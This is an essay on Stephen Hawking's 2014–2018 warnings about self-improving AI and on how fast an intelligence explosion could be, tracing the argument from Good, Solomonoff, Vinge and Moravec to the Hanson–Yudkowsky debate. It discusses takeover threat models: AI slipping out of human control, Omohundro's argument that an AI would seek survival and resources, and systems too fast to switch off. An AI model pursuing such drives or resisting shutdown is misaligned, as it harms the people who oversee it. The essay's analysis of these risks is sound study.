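# Hawking's warnings about self-improving AI, and how fast an intelligence explosion could be

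## What it would mean for AI to improve itself in a fraction of a second

In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that a full artificial intelligence would redesign itself "at an ever increasing rate", and that humans, whose biology evolves slowly, could not compete. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* gives no figure for that rate. Possible answers for how long an AI would take to go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it range from decades to, at the extreme, a fraction of a second. To judge the extreme answer, one has to know what "redesigning itself" could mean for a real machine, and which part of the process is supposed to take only a fraction of a second.

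### How developers make and change a model

A present-day AI system is built around a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and together the weights determine how the model behaves. A program sets the weights, rather than a person. It works through examples and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model's output misses the target. This long calculation is called a training run.

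The first stage, pre-training, processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, pictures or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers use "compute" to mean both the chips and the amount of arithmetic they perform. Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular job. Post-training then adjusts the same weights for particular skills. Developers may train the model on specialist material, such as a large collection of X-ray images, or use reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. A computer can often check answers in mathematics and coding, so reinforcement learning in these fields needs little human marking.

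When someone asks a finished model a question, the chips compute an answer from weights that normally stay fixed. A reasoning model first writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, which uses more compute and often gives a better answer. But this doesn't change the weights either, so even an hour of reasoning has no lasting effect on the model unless something stores the result.

People rarely use a model on its own. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. A model's scaffold (some engineers say harness) is the program around it that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) breaks a scaffold into a fixed text that opens every call to the model, code that carries out the model's requests to use tools, and code that extracts the final answer from the model's reply.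 A programmer or another AI can rewrite any of these without changing the model's weights.

### What there is to improve

An AI that improves itself could edit its own scaffold, devise further training that alters its own weights, or design better chips or better ways of manufacturing them. It could also design and train a successor, a new model with its own weights, in which case the improved system is separate from the one that designed it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what precisely the "self" in self-improvement is, and the answer greatly changes the timescale. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), puts redesigning a scaffold at seconds, designing better pre-training at months, and designing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the most advanced chips, at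 decades.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to the scaffold as typically faster and easier to undo than changes to the weights, but weight changes as more stable, with gains that carry over to many tasks.

Hebbar and colleagues tried changing both the scaffold and the weights of a single system. They had one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, supervise another, gpt-oss-120b. In each pass, gpt-oss-120b attempted a task inside its scaffold, and Claude read the complete log, then either rewrote the scaffold or started extra training. One task was to sort descriptions of Chinese criminal cases into 191 possible charges. Scaffold changes alone raised accuracy by 36.5 percentage points to 50.0%, where it stalled. Adding weight changes raised it to 70.1%. That last figure may overstate the improvement, since the training reward came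 from running the model's scripts on the test cases themselves, but the stall at 50% is still informative.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) offers a general account of such stalls. It treats a self-improving system as frozen weights plus changeable code, called the scaffold, and assumes that any given weights limit the quality the system can achieve with any scaffold within its reach. Improvement without limit would then require new weights or a new architecture. The ceiling is a plausible assumption, and it might be high. The paper also warns that frozen weights don't prove progress will soon level off, because the range of programs the system can reach may keep growing.

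In the *SIA* experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 supervised from the first pass to the last. The system it supervised improved, but nothing in the loop made Claude Sonnet 4.6 better at supervising.

### Recursive self-improvement, explosions and takeoff

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the work of producing better AI systems, which then do that work better in turn. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, Wen and colleagues (2026) likewise count repeated optimisation only if the gains strengthen the capacity to produce further gains. They find that existing systems do this in limited settings, but that no study has yet established self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

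Writers disagree about how much of the work humans can still be doing in recursive self-improvement. Ord applies the term to everything from cases where people do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, so by his definition it is already under way. *When AI builds itself*, from Claude's maker Anthropic, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says the company has not reached that point. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by a writer at OpenAI, complains that public debate conflates the two meanings, so that the long-standing practice of using AI to improve AI is met with the same alarm as handing over control of AI development. The wide meaning is more useful for questions of speed, since progress can start to accelerate well before humans are entirely out of the process.

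An intelligence explosion is a great acceleration of AI progress driven by recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) set the rough threshold at advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. Recursive self-improvement could fall short of that, bringing only a modest speed-up or stalling. Chan and colleagues concentrate on a software intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms, data and code alone while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. They focus on software because an improved model can go back to work on research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

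Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and takeoff speed refers to how long that transition takes. A one-month takeoff would be extremely fast by the standards of any earlier technology, but it would still last about 2.6 million seconds.

### Rounds, doubling times and kinds of growth

A round is one pass around the feedback loop: a system finds an improvement, builds it in, and becomes the improved system that starts the next pass. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, borrowing the term from the study of populations, where it means roughly the age of parents when their children are born. Doubling time is something else. It is how long a chosen measure of capability or efficiency takes to double, however many rounds that needs. If a round lasts a time T and raises the measure from A₁ to A₂, then

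doubling time = T ÷ log₂(A₂ ÷ A₁).

A three-month round that improves the measure by 50% gives a doubling time of about 5.1 months. If a round instead takes six months and multiplies the measure by a thousand, the doubling time falls to about 18 days, but a new system still appears only every six months. A very short doubling time is therefore no evidence of very short rounds, and readers need to check which of the two a claim about "speed" concerns.

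Growth can also follow different patterns. In each case in the table below, an imaginary measure of AI capability starts at 100 and gains 10 in the first month.

| Month | Linear: adds 10 a month | Exponential: adds 10% a month | Faster than exponential: adds 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and so on | Singular: no finite value at month 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
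| 3 | 130 | 133 | 172 | 138 |
| 6 | 160 | 177 | 577 | 220 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | 6,704 | 1,100 |
| 11 | 210 | 285 | 14,079 | past every finite value |

Linear growth adds the same amount each month, and exponential growth adds the same percentage. The fourth column extends an example of Ord's in which the percentage keeps rising. The last column shows singular growth, which in a mathematical model passes every finite level before a fixed date. It follows the formula 1,100 ÷ (11 − t), where t is the number of months, so the date here is month 11. At month 10 the singular column is still only a sixth of the fourth column, and it overtakes in the last few days before month 11. Rising percentages alone therefore don't show that a curve is heading for infinity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real capability to reach infinity, and he thinks modellers believe their equations will stop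 fitting reality some time before the date.

Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the measure. Chess programs have gained points on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players, at a roughly steady pace, which looks linear. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Measured in odds, the same programs have improved exponentially. Saying that AI is improving exponentially therefore means little without a specified measure, and the same is true of doubling times. Generation time largely avoids this problem because it can be measured with a clock.

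### What has to fit inside the second

The claim that AI could improve itself in a fraction of a second can mean three things: the whole takeoff might last less than a second, a single round of self-improvement might last that long, perhaps late in a process that began years before, or each step of the machine's calculations might.

The claim about steps of calculation is already true. Hebbar and colleagues also used their system to speed up an operation in AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein structures. The resulting code runs in 1,017 microseconds, about a thousandth of a second, compared with 1,161 for the previous best. Computers already took far less time than that to perform an elementary operation when Hawking gave his interview.

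Improvement is not necessarily equally quick, because training takes an enormous number of such steps, and many cannot start until earlier ones have finished. Chan and colleagues note that current training runs can take three months or more. Three months is about 7.6 billion intervals of 1,017 microseconds. The faster code itself was produced by repeatedly running code, reading logs and rewriting, and the time that process takes is separate from the time the finished code takes to run.

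Only the claims about the round and the whole takeoff need testing. The claim about the round depends largely on what counts as an improvement. Ren and colleagues treat memory as part of the scaffold, and a computer can write a line into memory in far less than a second. If every such line counted, sub-second rounds would be common and of little interest. A pass is a full round only if it includes finding the change as well as storing it, and leaves a better system to begin the next pass.

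A round of self-improvement could in principle be very short even if the whole takeoff were not. Suppose the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last. Twenty-five rounds then take almost exactly two years, and the twenty-sixth takes 0.94 seconds. People would have had two years of warning by then, most of it during the first few rounds. The example assumes that the halving continues, which a real machine might not manage.

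A takeoff that lasts less than a second from start to finish would require far more. Every round of improvement would have to fit into that second, including the earliest, when the system is only about as capable as a person and has to use existing chips, data and training methods.

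## What Hawking said about self-improving AI, 2014 to 2018

Hawking never said in his main statements about AI how long an intelligence explosion would take. The statements begin in April 2014 and end with a book published in October 2018, seven months after his death, and they repeat much of the same wording. Some of them don't discuss self-improvement.

### The 2014 article and the BBC interview

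Hawking published *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* in the Huffington Post in April 2014, the month Hollywood released *Transcendence*, a film about an intelligent machine. He wrote the article with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a well-known AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The Independent ran a nearly identical text on 1 May, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, with Hawking's name in the headline.

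Only two sentences of the article bear directly on self-improvement. In the first, the four scientists argue that no law of physics stops particles from forming arrangements that compute better than a human brain. In the second, they call an "explosive transition" possible, because machines of superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design. They credit the idea to Good and mention that the writer Vernor Vinge called the outcome a singularity. They give no indication of speed beyond the word "explosive". The phrase "a few decades" appears only in a comparison. If a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, they write, humanity would hardly answer that it would leave the lights on, yet this was more or less how it was treating AI. They worry about control, arguing that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it and in the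 long term on whether anyone can.

Hawking gave his better-known warning on 2 December 2014. He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer, and Intel had just built him a new system that predicted his next word. When the BBC asked him about it, he said that such primitive AI had been very useful, but warned that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He then said that it would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate.

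News outlets printed that remark in slightly different forms. RNZ's *AI could be a 'threat to mankind'* (2014) includes an opening clause that the BBC's report leaves out, "once humans develop artificial intelligence", so the takeoff he had in mind starts after people have built the first such system. The Register's *Hawking* (2014) says the AI "will" take off, where the BBC and RNZ use "would", a small change that turns a conditional warning into a forecast.

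"An ever increasing rate" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. It fits both ordinary exponential growth and growth that would reach infinity by a fixed date. Even money in a savings account at fixed interest fits, because each year's interest is larger than the last. The phrase also sets no timescale, so it could describe a process that took three centuries.

Hawking came closest to giving a number in the same week, in an interview for the Financial Times article *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*. He said AI could become a real danger "in the not-too-distant future" if it became able to design improvements to itself. He said genetic engineering could make humans more capable, but people would wait about 18 years to see any benefit, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months, according to Moore's Law. At that rate, computers would double twelve times in 18 years,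 improving by a factor of about 4,000.

That comparison makes a fair case that machines could overtake people, but it doesn't describe self-improvement. Human engineers produced those doublings, in factories that took years to build, and a constant doubling time is ordinary exponential growth. If a self-improving AI's doubling time were 18 months, each doubling would take about 47 million seconds.

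### The Reddit answers of 2015

In January 2015 Hawking signed an open letter drafted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. He sat on the institute's scientific advisory board. The letter's central recommendation was more research into making AI systems robust and beneficial, so that they do what people want. This recommendation does not concern how fast an AI might improve.

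Hawking gave his most careful account of self-improvement in October 2015, when he answered questions from Reddit users. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces his answers. One user doubted that a creature could build something more intelligent than itself. Hawking replied that humans are smarter than their ape-like ancestors and that Einstein was smarter than his parents. These examples show that intelligence can rise from one generation to the next, but they don't quite answer the question, because apes did not design humans. Hawking then wrote that the important threshold is the point where an AI becomes better than people at designing AI, because it can then improve itself recursively without human help. If that happens, he wrote, "we may face an intelligence explosion" that ends with machines whose intelligence exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails.

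This condition is stricter than the one in the BBC interview, where AI takes off once humans have developed it, because a machine could match people at most things and still be worse than the best engineers at designing AI. Hawking also says in this answer where the process starts and roughly how far it goes, but not how long it takes.

Another user, a recent graduate in AI, asked whether Hawking was worried about current systems or about a distant future. He said the distant future, and that AI researchers had no consensus on how long human-level AI would take. He told readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know for sure whether it would happen in their lifetime. He thought the safety work might take decades, so he wanted it to begin at once "rather than the night before the first strong AI is switched on".

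In the same year, he was less cautious with the Spanish newspaper El País, telling it that computers will overtake humans at some point within the next 100 years, according to IBTimes UK's *Stephen Hawking is really worried about artificial intelligence*. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because a hundred years is longer than most lifetimes, but he said "will" while warning others against certainty.

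A teacher of AI complained on Reddit that the press kept presenting Hawking's view as a belief in evil machines. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented it. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote, meaning that a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals weren't aligned with theirs. He compared this to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but floods a valley with an anthill in it. Replying to a biologist, he accepted that a designed machine need not have the drives that evolution gives animals and could in principle have any goal. But he cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that surviving and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so a very intelligent AI would probably develop a drive towards both.

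Hawking's anthill warning applies even if AI improves slowly, because the anthill floods whether the dam takes a week or ten years to fill. But if a system improves slowly enough, people can notice that they gave it the wrong goals and correct them, which is one reason to want the decades of preparation that Hawking asked for.

### From the Cambridge speech to the last book

Hawking spoke at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence on 19 October 2016, and a full transcript accompanies the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. He argued that there is no deep difference between what a brain and a computer can achieve, so computers can in theory match human intelligence and then exceed it. He did not mention self-improvement. The dangers he listed included autonomous weapons, economic disruption and new means of oppression, and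 he said that AI might develop "a will of its own" in conflict with that of humans. This could mean only that an AI has a goal people don't share, though the phrase sounds malevolent.

By 2017 Hawking had become more pessimistic about whether people would hold back. In a Wired interview, which Galeon's *Stephen Hawking warns AI could replace humanity* quotes at length, he reasoned that because people already design computer viruses, "someone will design AI that improves and replicates itself". In the BBC interview the AI takes off on its own, but here someone deliberately builds it to improve and spread, so the outcome depends less on a laboratory accident and more on whether anyone can stop everyone willing to try. Price's *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reported the same interview as a prediction that AI would eventually replace humanity altogether,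 although Hawking said only that he feared it "may".

Days later he told the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, that effective AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation or the worst. "We just don't know," he said (Detrick, 2017, *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty*).

*Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, the AI chapter of the posthumous *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018), is his last statement on the subject. Much of it repeats earlier material. The comparisons with snails and ants come from Reddit, the explosive transition from the joint 2014 article, the ever-increasing rate from the BBC interview, and the joke that history is mostly the history of stupidity from the Cambridge speech. The chapter therefore adds little independent evidence of what he believed, though it does present the joint article's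 argument under his name alone.

The chapter gives a fuller basis for the hundred-year prediction. Hawking writes that if computers keep doubling their speed and memory every eighteen months, they are likely to overtake humans in intelligence at some point in the next century. El País had "will" instead of "likely". A hundred years of such doubling would multiply computing power by about 10²⁰. Computers might pass humans long before then, but the inference still depends on the assumption that intelligence arrives once there is enough raw computing power.

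### The argument and its gap

Together, Hawking's statements make a three-step argument. First, matter can compute better than a brain. Second, once a machine designs AI better than people do, each new machine can design the next. Third, biological evolution is too slow for humans to keep up.

The first step is the most secure. Brains are physical objects that evolved under limits on size and energy, and it would be odd if they happened to be the best computers that physics allows. But even if something better can exist, we can't infer how long it would take to find, because the laws of physics also permit many machines that nobody knows how to build.

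The third step, as Hawking usually put it, makes the wrong comparison by setting machine improvement against slow biological evolution. Humans have improved computers with brains that hardly changed, by writing things down, training each other and building better tools. To leave people behind, machines would have to do research faster than people do, including people who use AI themselves. Hawking also expected human biology to change. The World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) reports that he expected genetic engineering to produce a breed of superhumans, and in the AI chapter he looks forward to connecting brains directly to computers. His 18-year figure is a better argument than slow evolution, since even genetically engineered humans would need time to grow up.

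The argument therefore depends mostly on the second step. Being able to repeat an improvement doesn't make the next one bigger or quicker. An AI might find the easy improvements first and then take longer and longer over each of the rest, so that it improves itself recursively at an ever *decreasing* rate. The rate keeps increasing only if each gain in ability more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the next problem. Hawking asserts this without arguing for it, and leaves the reasoning to Good.

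### Whether he ever gave a duration

Hawking said that computers double their speed every eighteen months and might overtake people within a hundred years, and in his Reddit answers he said that working out how to make AI safe might take decades. None of these figures is an estimate of how long AI would take to go from designing AI slightly better than people do to being as far above people in intelligence as people are above snails.

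The phrase "fractions of a second" appears in none of the Hawking statements described here, and no known English or Spanish publication attributes it to him. A lost interview or a report in another language might still contain it. Perhaps somebody combined his phrase "ever increasing rate" with the common knowledge that computers calculate quickly, but that is a guess.

His wording does leave room for rounds that keep shrinking until one lasts less than a second, but Hawking never drew that conclusion.

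### How others replied at the time

Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, was more optimistic. He told the BBC he believed that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time" and that it would help solve many of the world's problems. The BBC report does not give his reasons for expecting control to last. He partly agreed with Hawking, however. He expected full AI within the next few decades, sooner than Hawking's hundred years required, and conceded that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people would help them, ignore them or destroy them. Hawking seems to have remembered Carpenter's phrase. He uses the words "decently long time" in *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, where he attributes to unnamed others the belief that people can control the pace of technology. He replies that, although he is known as an optimist about humanity,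 he is "not so sure".

Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, responded to the Reddit answers in Business Insider Australia's *Stephen Hawking predicts a dark future where we're ruled by intelligent machines*. He argued that informational and computational limits apply to any intelligent system, human or machine. He accepted that computers could become smarter than people, and in many ways already were, but said they would not become omniscient. This is a good reply to the 2014 article's claim that there are "no fundamental limits" to what can be achieved, which goes far beyond what the point about particles supports. It is a much weaker reply to the rest, because a machine could be as far above humans as humans are above snails without being omniscient. A ceiling on intelligence also doesn't limit how fast machines could reach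 it.

David Dowe, a computer scientist writing in The Conversation, largely agreed with Hawking. He noted that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had given a similar warning in 1967. Solomonoff expected AI to arrive suddenly: researchers would have no practical experience of serious machine intelligence, and "a month or so later" they would have a very intelligent machine. Hawking gave no duration in the exchange, and the only one mentioned was this estimate, which Solomonoff described as a feeling.

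Dowe added a concern that does not depend on an intelligence explosion. People were already automating air traffic control, mine trucks and share trading, and faults in such systems can do harm without any intention behind them. Some systems could be so fast, and built from such small components, that people would find them hard to repair or even to switch off. Speed of operation can be dangerous even in a machine that never improves itself, such as a trading program that loses a fortune within a second.

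Royston Ingram, reporting for Imperial College London, counted the college's Murray Shanahan among many academics who were less pessimistic than Hawking, but the written report includes none of Shanahan's arguments. Neither Carpenter nor Dietterich challenged the assumption that each improvement would make the next one come sooner. The AI researcher François Chollet challenged it in 2017.

### The warnings in circulation in 2026

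News sites revived Hawking's warnings repeatedly in 2026, especially after 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The retellings vary a lot in quality. Infobae's *La advertencia de Stephen Hawking sobre el avance de la IA* (2026), from April, gives the 2014, 2016 and 2017 statements with their dates, mostly in faithful translation. IrtaFax's *Стівен Гокінг застерігав людство про ризики ШІ*, a Ukrainian article from October, draws directly on the Reddit answers and the Cambridge transcript, and includes his remark that researchers had no agreed date for human-level AI. Mediafax's *Stephen Hawking a avertizat că o elită de „supraoameni" ar putea domina*, a Romanian article also from October, keeps the anthill analogy and explains that he was describing scenarios rather than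 scientific certainties.

Other outlets changed Hawking's claim. In the version on TVOvermind, an entertainment site, AI could redesign itself at an "unprecedented rate". This drops the acceleration in Hawking's sentence, since a steady rate could also be unprecedented. Новини.LIVE's *Последнее предупреждение Стивена Хокинга об ИИ*, which credits the Indian broadcaster WION, keeps the ever increasing rate but has the process begin at a certain level of autonomy. Hawking's condition on Reddit was skill at designing AI, which an autonomous system may well lack.

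Some accounts also get dates and documents wrong. TSN's *Конец человечества уже близок?*, a Russian-language retelling of an article on the British site LADbible, places the BBC warning a few months before Hawking's death, but it came more than three years before. It places the Wired interview a year before his death, but he gave it only four months before. TVOvermind describes a 2015 open letter, signed by about a thousand researchers, as a letter to the United Nations about unregulated AI development. This seems to be a garbled account of a second letter that Hawking supported that July. Semana's *Stephen Hawking y su advertencia sobre el futuro ante una inteligencia artificial* correctly describes that letter as a call to restrict offensive autonomous weapons, which its backers presented at an AI conference.

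The worst case is an undated article in the Argentine newspaper El Cronista, which attributes to the BBC interview a quotation about robots taking control and redesigning themselves to defeat humans. The BBC's report does not contain that sentence, and Hawking had rejected a similar picture of evil machines on Reddit.

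## The argument for runaway self-improvement, 1965 to 2014

Hawking and his co-authors credited the idea of an explosive transition to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German ciphers. Good's argument takes up only a few lines of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He did not say how long the process would take, but over the next fifty years other writers gave estimates ranging from minutes to decades.

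### Good's premises

Good states the first three of the steps below. His conclusion also needs the last three, which he leaves out.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Each better machine could design one that is better still.
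5. The machines would actually do this work, and would have the materials and equipment to build what they design.
6. Each round of design and construction would take no longer than the one before, or not much longer.

Good concludes from this that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Only the sixth step concerns speed. If each round took ten years, the machines would still leave people behind, but over several generations. The word "explosion" suggests a quick process, but none of the stated premises supports that.

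Good's argument starts with a machine that beats the cleverest person at everything, while Hawking's threshold on Reddit was only that an AI should be better than people at designing AI. Good thought people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he expected its designers to need a better understanding of the human brain or human thought first. He was wrong about the date, which doesn't undermine the six steps, since none of them includes one, but does show that the argument is little help in predicting timing.

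### Solomonoff's equations

In 1967, Ray Solomonoff felt that a very intelligent machine would follow "a month or so" after the first serious one, but when he later used equations to estimate the gap, the result was years. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), he imagined a community of computer scientists whose work halves the price of computing every four years. At some point, people can buy machines that do the same research. When there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, the community has doubled, and he assumed that the price would then halve every two years.

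Let c be the size of the whole community, human and artificial, starting at 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The first equation means that cheaper computing adds researchers faster. The second means that more researchers make computing cheaper faster. The constant A is ln 2 ÷ 4, or about 0.173, which gives the four-year halving when c is 1. Together the two equations give

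dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because growth depends on the square of c, any spending above zero makes the community pass every finite size by a fixed date, which depends on the budget. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the human community (R = 1), Solomonoff's figure is 4.62 years. At a tenth of that spending it is 11.11 years, and at a hundredth it is 21.51. Solving the equation exactly gives slightly shorter times of about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years.

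Solomonoff then estimated that hardware with the power of a human brain cost perhaps $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. After forty more years of falling prices, they would cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the infinity point about 11 years later. Solomonoff remarked that "infinity is a bit high" and settled for a community at least 100 times its starting size. Most of that growth comes late in his model. At $10 million a year, the community takes nearly ten years to grow tenfold, reaches 100 times its starting size about a year later, and would reach the infinity point about six weeks after that.

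Solomonoff did not believe the last part of his curve. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped holding, and he thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Past progress had depended on replacing one technology with another, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" in technologies nobody had yet discovered. The equations also leave out manufacturing, so a discovery lowers the price of computing as soon as somebody makes it.

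In an afterthought, he suggested that he might have overestimated how large a machine would have to be to match the whole community. He argued that it is better to have the expertise of two people in one head than to have two experts in one room, because scientists have to communicate through speech and writing, while the parts of a single large machine could share everything they know in full detail.

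### The four-year series

Ord credits Solomonoff with a simpler version, which is easier to check. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and they themselves run on those computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of research takes them one year. The one after that takes six months. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

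and the sum never exceeds four however many terms it has. These round numbers do not come from the 1985 essay, where the halving time starts at four years and the answer depends on spending. They do match an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made on an internet mailing list in 1996. Computer power doubles every two years, he wrote, or rather every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. It would therefore reach infinity four years after computer researchers reached human equivalence.

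The economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that computer power would double every two subjective years. The second objection is the more damaging, because Yudkowsky's series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each doubling took twice as much research as the last, researchers who worked twice as fast would still need two years for each one, and growth would be merely exponential.

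Two years later, Yudkowsky (1998) conceded much of this on the same mailing list. He said the series illustrated positive feedback but did not describe a plausible situation, because nothing justified an endless run of doublings at a fixed subjective pace. But he thought the truth was more extreme, because the series counted only speed and ignored gains in intelligence and new technologies such as machines built atom by atom. He guessed that the singularity would come between one hour and one year after an AI reached transhuman scientific ability. He gave no calculation for either figure, and described his knowledge of fast hardware as an amateur's.

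### How much machines have to speed up

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, asked how far he could weaken the assumption behind such models before the infinity disappeared. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) began with the optimistic case, in which every new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, computers improve exponentially, as in Moore's Law. If computers add the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, their speed reaches infinity at a fixed date. The same happens if people keep working alongside the computers.

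He thought the starting assumption was "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a larger store takes more computation. So he tried weaker links between knowledge and computing power. Growth was an ordinary exponential when computing power rose only in proportion to knowledge, but he was surprised to find that growth again became infinite when computing power rose as the square of knowledge.

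The reason is easier to see with separate generations of machines. Suppose the first generation takes a year to produce the next, and each later generation has the same amount of work to do. If the second generation is twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast, and so on, the total time in years is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which slowly grows past any limit, so the infinite point never arrives. If the second generation is instead four times as fast as the first, the third nine times as fast, and so on, the total is 1 + ¼ + ⅑ + …, which never exceeds about 1.64 years.

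A revised note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), located the boundary more exactly. Moravec set the rate of growth equal to the current level x raised to some power. With a power of 2, x becomes infinite at time 1; with 1.1, at time 10; and with 1.01, at time 100. The infinity disappears only when the power drops to 1, which gives exponential growth. He also found a narrow range of cases in between, where growth is faster than exponential but x never becomes infinite in finite time. One of these, dx/dt = x(1 + log x), gives double exponential growth.

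Moravec chose units that remove all constants from his equations, so time 10 could mean ten days or ten centuries. The equations show which kinds of feedback run away, but not how soon they do.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the word singularity, doubted that growth would reach infinity. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec that Ord describes, he asked how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". He preferred a model of double exponential growth, which he believed was already visible in the long-run record of technology. Growth would take this form if each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because each learns a little from the rest.

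Kurzweil's objection rules out infinite growth, but the growth is still almost as fast. In Moravec's double exponential, x grows from 1 to about 10⁶⁴ by time 5. If the unit of time were a year, that would be infinite for practical purposes.

### Vinge's "blink of an eye"

Vernor Vinge, whose singularity Moravec was trying to put into equations, was a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk at a NASA symposium in March 1993, he said that superhuman intelligence would throw away all the previous rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye" (Vinge, 1993). No other phrase in this early literature comes as close to a fraction of a second. Taken literally, it would mean that the change takes a few tenths of a second, the length of a blink.

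The surrounding text makes a literal reading unlikely. The sentence begins "From the human point of view", which suggests that Vinge meant how sudden the change would seem. Another version, *TECHNOLOGICAL SINGULARITY*, lacks those words, so it reads more like a measurement. In the next sentence Vinge predicts that developments people expected in a million years, if ever, would probably happen within the next century. He refers to a story by the novelist Greg Bear for changes that happen in a matter of hours. When he asks what would have happened "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first awakening, he says he has only analogies to offer, such as the rise of humankind.

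Vinge supplied a version of the step that Good had left out. He argued that progress driven by greater intelligence would include creating still more intelligent beings "on a still-shorter time scale". Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can test them. People can test ideas in their heads, which he thought is thousands of times faster than natural selection for many problems, and machines could run such simulations even faster. This is a decent argument that the thinking would speed up. It applies less well to problems that nobody can simulate, where people have to build the thing and see whether it works.

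Vinge also described how the process might fail. If brains turned out to need far more computing power than most experts believed, hardware progress could level off because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work. Computers would then become very powerful but would never design their own improvements. Vinge still expected superhuman intelligence, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

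### Hanson against Yudkowsky, 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to their disagreement in late 2008 in a long series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI very quickly improving its own abilities. Yudkowsky expected one AI to go from modest ability to far beyond everybody else in weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

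His main reason was that earlier feedback loops had left out the most important part, the brains of the designers, which stayed the same even as people used computers to design better computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined giving engineers at the chip maker Intel computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that the engineers could not study them. He thought Moore's Law would hardly speed up, because the engineers' own thinking set the pace. An AI that improved its own design would also improve the thinking that went into the next design.

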